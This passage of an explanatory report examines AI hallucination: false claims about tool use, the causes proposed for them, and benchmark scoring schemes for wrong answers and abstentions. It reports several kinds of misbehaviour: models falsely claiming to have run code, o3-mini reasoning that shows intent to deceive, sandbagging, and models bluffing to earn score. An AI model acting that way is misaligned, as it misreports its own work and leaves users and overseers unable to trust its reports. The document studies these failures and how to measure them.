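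OpenAI found a related problem when it replayed parts of real coding sessions from inside the company. GPT-5.5 acted as though existing work was its own more often than GPT-5.4 did, though nearly all the misbehaviour in this comparison was low severity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* reports that GPT-5.6 tends more than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. This is a different problem, because a model that does too much may still report accurately what it did.

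### Mistake or lie?

A false claim to have run code is a hallucination whether or not the model "knew" it was false, although some researchers, including Farquhar and colleagues, treat lies separately. The distinction affects the remedy. Better information may be enough to correct a model that is mistaken about its tools, but a model that conceals its failures might use that information to conceal them better.

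Models may claim to have used tools because they imitate people. Their training text contains many messages from programmers who really did run the code, and a model that continues a conversation in that style will make the same sort of claim. Imitation would also explain why o3, according to users, said it had spent a weekend reading their documents. The claim is otherwise puzzling, because nobody would believe it and users have no reason to prefer a weekend of reading to 36 seconds.

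Others attribute such claims to reinforcement learning. If a grader can't tell whether a model ran the code, an answer that claims to have run it may score higher than one that admits it didn't. Gurram's results show that both simple graders and people can make this mistake. But this can't be the full explanation, because the mathematics training in *The Reasoning Trap* involved no tools and still led to more invented tools. Rewards might explain that result more simply, since a model that never gains anything by declining to answer may learn always to produce something.

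Models may also lack information about their own tools. The same model can have a code interpreter in one product and none in another. The software behind WildChat sent the model only the conversation and some sampling settings, with no description of what the chatbot could do. A false claim that it could open a link may therefore have come from this missing information. This explanation is weaker for a claim to have *already* opened the link, because the conversation contained no sign that the model had done so. It also doesn't fit the model that kept inventing tools after Yin and colleagues had instructed it to use only those provided.

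The most direct evidence for knowing deception comes from models' written reasoning. Halstead and Westover gave o3-mini tasks beyond its abilities, such as working out a program's result by following its algorithm exactly. They report that its reasoning frequently revealed an intention to deceive the user. They suggest this could result from deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training models to reason about written rules, but also propose rival hypotheses and experiments to test them. A model's written reasoning may not match the computation behind its answer, so even an apparent intention to deceive isn't conclusive evidence.

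Testers can also compare what a model claims with what it appears to believe. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) checks whether models contradict their own beliefs when pressured to lie, and measures this separately from accuracy, which is whether those beliefs are true. A tester could do the same for tools by asking a model, in a neutral conversation, whether it can run code. If the model reliably says no but claims to have run code when a user demands a result, ignorance of its tools is a poor explanation for the claim.

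Changing the situation can also help explain a model's behaviour. *Why did my model do that?* describes tests of DeepSeek-R1 and o3 in a setting where both models had sandbagged, meaning they had performed worse than they could. After varying the setting, the researchers concluded that confusion about what the user wanted explained nearly all of the sandbagging. A reply disputes this for o3, citing more detailed tests that also varied the consequences the model faced. What looks like scheming can therefore turn out to be a misunderstanding, but a few variations may not be enough to prove it.

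Each explanation of false claims about tools predicts something different.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Imitation of human text | The claims are already common before reinforcement learning, and many couldn't improve any grade |
| Rewards for apparent success | The claims increase in training with graders that can't see the tool record, and decrease with graders that can |
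| Poor knowledge of its own tools | An accurate list of tools in the prompt removes most of the claims |
| Knowing deception | The model correctly denies having used the tool when asked neutrally, and its claims depend on the risk of being caught |

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same model. For example, imitation could produce the first false claims, and rewards could then make them more frequent. Outsiders can run the last two tests on any model they can prompt, but the first two require earlier versions of the model and training records, which usually only developers have.

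The test for deception also needs a control. If a model stops making false claims when a tester tells it that the user will see the record of its tool calls, it may have been hiding something, or the warning may have prompted it to check the record. To separate these possibilities, the tester can also tell the model to check the record without mentioning that anyone else will see it. If the false claims continue after that instruction and stop only when the model is told that the user will see the record, concealment becomes the more likely explanation.

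## What do benchmark scores show about the cause of errors?

Most benchmarks report accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly. A model that answers a third of the questions correctly scores 33% whether it abstains on the rest or invents answers to them. Kalai and colleagues give a real example from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got 24% right, 75% wrong and abstained on 1%, while its later gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right, 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. Anyone choosing by accuracy would pick o4-mini, even though it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

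### Accuracy, attempts and the hallucination rate

Some benchmarks count wrong answers and abstentions separately. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced one with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. They work for Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. If *R*, *W*, *P* and *A* are the numbers of right answers, wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions, and *N* is their total, then

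$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{R}{N} \qquad \text{attempt rate} = \frac{R+W+P}{N}$$

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{W}{W+P+A} \qquad \text{net score} = 100\cdot\frac{R-W}{N}$$

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right. Because the denominator excludes right answers, the rate can be very high for a model that is usually correct.

GPT-5.5, for example, had an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026). Out of every 100 questions, it answered 57 correctly and 37 incorrectly (86% of the remaining 43). The other 6 were abstentions or partial answers. These figures match its net score of 20 (57 − 37) on the leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*.

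About 39% of GPT-5.5's answers were false (37 of 94), though the 86% is easy to misread as that share. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* makes this kind of mistake when it describes the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. It also reports 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which can't both be shares of the same total because they add up to more than 100%.

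The table compares GPT-5.5 with its two main rivals in April 2026, using counts per 100 questions. The rivals' counts follow from their published hallucination rates and net scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partial | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86% | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55 | 22 | 22 | 50% | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46 | 20 | 35 | 36% | 26 |

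Each model comes first on one measure: GPT-5.5 on accuracy, Opus 4.7 on hallucination rate and Gemini on net score.

### Results in late 2026

When the benchmark came out in November 2025, only three models had a net score above zero, and the best scored 4.8. Artificial Analysis has since replaced it with a 3,000-question version that leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the new scores aren't comparable with the old ones.

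Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. These scores imply about 12 wrong answers and 9 abstentions or partial answers per 100 questions, and a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at about 4%. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that Carbon's rate is the lowest among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly. Carbon's accuracy can't be much above 65%, because its net score would then be among the top three, and it isn't. Carbon therefore gives one or two wrong answers per 100 questions, but it abstains or answers partially on between a third and just over half of them.

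A model can get a low rate by declining to answer almost every question, so the rate alone is weak evidence of what the model knows. LFM3-1.7B, with fewer than 2 billion weights, comes next at 8%. On the older version, Artificial Analysis recorded a rate of 1% for the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B.

Some scores also come from setups that use more than one model. When Claude Fable 5 set a record on the older version in June 2026, the weaker Opus 4.8 answered 9% of the questions in its place (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Fable 5.2's leading score also comes from a setup with a fallback.

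### Why a model can know more and invent more

A model's hallucination rate can rise even when it gives no new false answers. Suppose that out of 100 questions, a model gets 40 right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 40. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of wrong answers and abstentions combined, which is 20/60, or 33%. If further training teaches it the answers to 20 of the questions it abstained on, it gets 60 right and still gets 20 wrong, but the rate rises to 20/40, or 50%.

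Answering more often when unsure also raises the rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* gives this explanation for Opus 5's hallucination rate, which was 50%, 14 points higher than Opus 4.8's. Opus 5 still scored 7 points higher overall. If Opus 4.8 got between 40% and 60% of the questions right, these figures imply that Opus 5 got about 8 to 10 more right per 100, and 1 to 3 more wrong. More than half of the rise in the rate would then come from its smaller denominator, the number of questions not answered correctly.

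Knowing more might also make a model's remaining gaps harder to notice. A model that knows about more people will recognise more names, and familiar names can suppress refusals, as Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. However, benchmark scores can't show whether this happens.

### Tests without search or credit for doubt

AA-Omniscience gives models no tools, while many chatbots can search the web. A model that invents an answer in the test might look up the correct one in ordinary use, so the hallucination rate doesn't predict how many false answers users of a chatbot with search will see. The test is still relevant to those users, because a model that can't tell which facts it lacks may also fail to search for them.

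Another objection is that the benchmark has no grade for doubt, since it marks every answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. If the model replies "I'm not sure, but maybe 3 March" and the date is wrong, a grader who looks only at the date will count the reply as a hallucination. A model that expressed its uncertainty instead of refusing, as Yona and colleagues propose, could therefore score worse than one that refused.

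### The incentive to guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist after post-training partly because most benchmarks reward guessing. If a benchmark gives one point for a right answer and none for anything else, a guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average, and an abstention scores zero. A random guess at someone's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

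Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and have a 20% chance of guessing the right answer to each of the others. One abstains on the remaining 40 and scores 60, while the other guesses and scores 68 on average, with 32 wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues compare this to students bluffing in exams, and think that developers who choose training data and methods by accuracy will end up with models that bluff.

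Nearly all the popular benchmarks they reviewed give no credit for admitting ignorance. Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say “I don't know”?* (2026) counts nine out of ten in their table.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai and colleagues tested this incentive on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered SimpleQA's 4,326 questions twice and abstained when it judged that its two answers disagreed. This reduced errors for all four models but also lowered accuracy, because some of the discarded answers were right. A developer who cared only about accuracy would reject the method. The experiment shows that the incentive exists, but doesn't measure how much hallucination it has caused in current models.

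### Confidence targets

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. The question gives a confidence target *t*, and the model should answer only if it is more than *t* likely to be right. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The average score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

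which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 for *t* = 0.5, 3 for *t* = 0.75 and 9 for *t* = 0.9. (The 2025 paper misprints the second as 2.)

If a model is 60% sure that someone's birthday is 3 July, answering at *t* = 0.5 earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 points on average, so the model should answer. At *t* = 0.75, answering earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average, so the model should abstain. With no penalty for wrong answers, it should always answer. The same model can therefore guess in a quiz and abstain when a mistake would have serious consequences.

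The choice of target can reverse a ranking. Fable 5.2 beats Gemini 4 Carbon on AA-Omniscience's net score, which uses a penalty of 1. With a penalty of 9 and the same answers, Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, while Carbon would score at least 20. The models might answer differently if the prompt stated the penalty.

Kalai and colleagues tested this on the same four models by adding the scoring rule to each SimpleQA question, in an equivalent form that gives partial credit for abstaining. They compared ordinary answers with the method that checks two answers for agreement. The method now scored better than ordinary answering for every model at every penalty. But with no penalty, the models had to pick the better of their two answers instead of abstaining, so that improvement came from a different method.

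The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the method, so they would have done better by never answering. The remedy has a serious weakness, because stating a target helps only if the model can estimate its own chance of being right. Training on such questions might improve those estimates, but the experiment involved no training. It also did not test whether a model trained this way would abstain when a user asks a question without mentioning a penalty.

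### Partial adoption in 2026

Some evaluators have begun to penalise false answers. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the company's main index, a weighted average of nine tests. One of them, AA-Omniscience, makes up 15% of the index, with 10 percentage points for accuracy and 5 for avoiding hallucinations (1 minus the hallucination rate). Outside the index, the company runs a test of legal work that gives no credit for a task if the result contains a material hallucination.

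Most of the index still gives credit only for right answers. HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 very hard academic questions, makes up 10% of the index. Models are asked how confident they are, but the index uses only their share of right answers.

Using the hallucination rate as a separate component can also have a perverse effect. Suppose Fable 5.2 learned one more answer in every 100, on a question where it now abstains. Its accuracy would rise from 79% to 80%, but its hallucination rate would rise from 12/21 to 12/20. Its contribution to the index would change from

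$$10 \times 0.79 + 5 \times \left(1 - \tfrac{12}{21}\right) \approx 10.04$$

to

$$10 \times 0.80 + 5 \times \left(1 - \tfrac{12}{20}\right) = 10.00$$

The model would lose a little credit for learning a fact. The net score avoids this problem, since it would rise from 67 to 68.

### Questions with no answer available

A benchmark gives more evidence about the causes of errors if its designers decide in advance whether the model could have the answer. Şenol and colleagues did this with the 3,000 questions they used to compare 14 models. A wrong answer about one of their invented entities can't be a failure to recall a stored fact, because there is no fact to store. The same is true of values missing from a document, and failed recall is also a poor explanation for errors about events after training. The cause is unclear only for errors about obscure facts, which Şenol and colleagues expect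 models to have trouble retrieving but can't guarantee are missing from the models.

The researchers sort responses into abstentions, hedged answers, unqualified right answers and unqualified wrong answers. The restraint score is the share of responses that are abstentions or hedges. The score for avoiding hallucination is the share that aren't unqualified wrong answers. If a model abstains on 60 of 100 questions, hedges on 10, gets 5 right and gets 25 wrong, it scores 0.70 for restraint and 0.75 for avoiding hallucination. Unlike AA-Omniscience, this scheme gives credit for expressing doubt.

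A third score measures whether the model's stated confidence matches how often its unqualified answers are right. Among the 14 models, those that held back more often didn't reliably do better on this score, though 14 is too few to rule out a link. A model that often holds back may therefore still be overconfident when it does answer.

A model that always abstained would get full marks for restraint and for avoiding hallucination, because the model shouldn't be able to answer any of the questions. Testers also need answerable questions to tell whether a model is cautious or just unhelpful.

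False answers also differ in style. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, all three were wrong. ChatGPT's answer began with a note that the letters can have several meanings, Claude's named an investment fund and described it as trading on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek's began with "Of course!" All three answers get the same right-or-wrong score, although the made-up detail about the stock exchange could mislead a reader more than a vague guess.

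### Causes that scores leave open

A model may abstain on a question it could have answered correctly. A tester can check by asking the question again with no penalty for wrong answers and an instruction to guess. Suppose a model abstains on 30 questions at a target of *t* = 0.5 and gets 12 of them right when told to guess. It then knew at most 12 of the answers, since some of the right guesses may have been luck. Abstaining was still the better choice at that target, because the guesses were right only 40% of the time.

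Wrong answers are harder to interpret. AA-Omniscience asks a model each question once, so a wrong answer may reflect a missing fact, a failure to recall a stored one, a mistake in reasoning or an unlucky sample. WikiProfile can separate missing facts from recall failures because it also tests each fact in its original context. AA-Omniscience doesn't, so a developer can't tell from a hallucination rate of 57% whether to add training data, let the model think for longer or teach it to abstain.

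Repeating the questions would at least show which errors were unlucky samples. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, which Rojas (2026) describes in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, measures how often models get easy questions right every time. The best model scored 92.4%. If a question counts only when every attempt is right, a model that fails it once in 100 attempts loses as much credit as one that always fails it. The number of correct attempts on each question would tell these cases apart.
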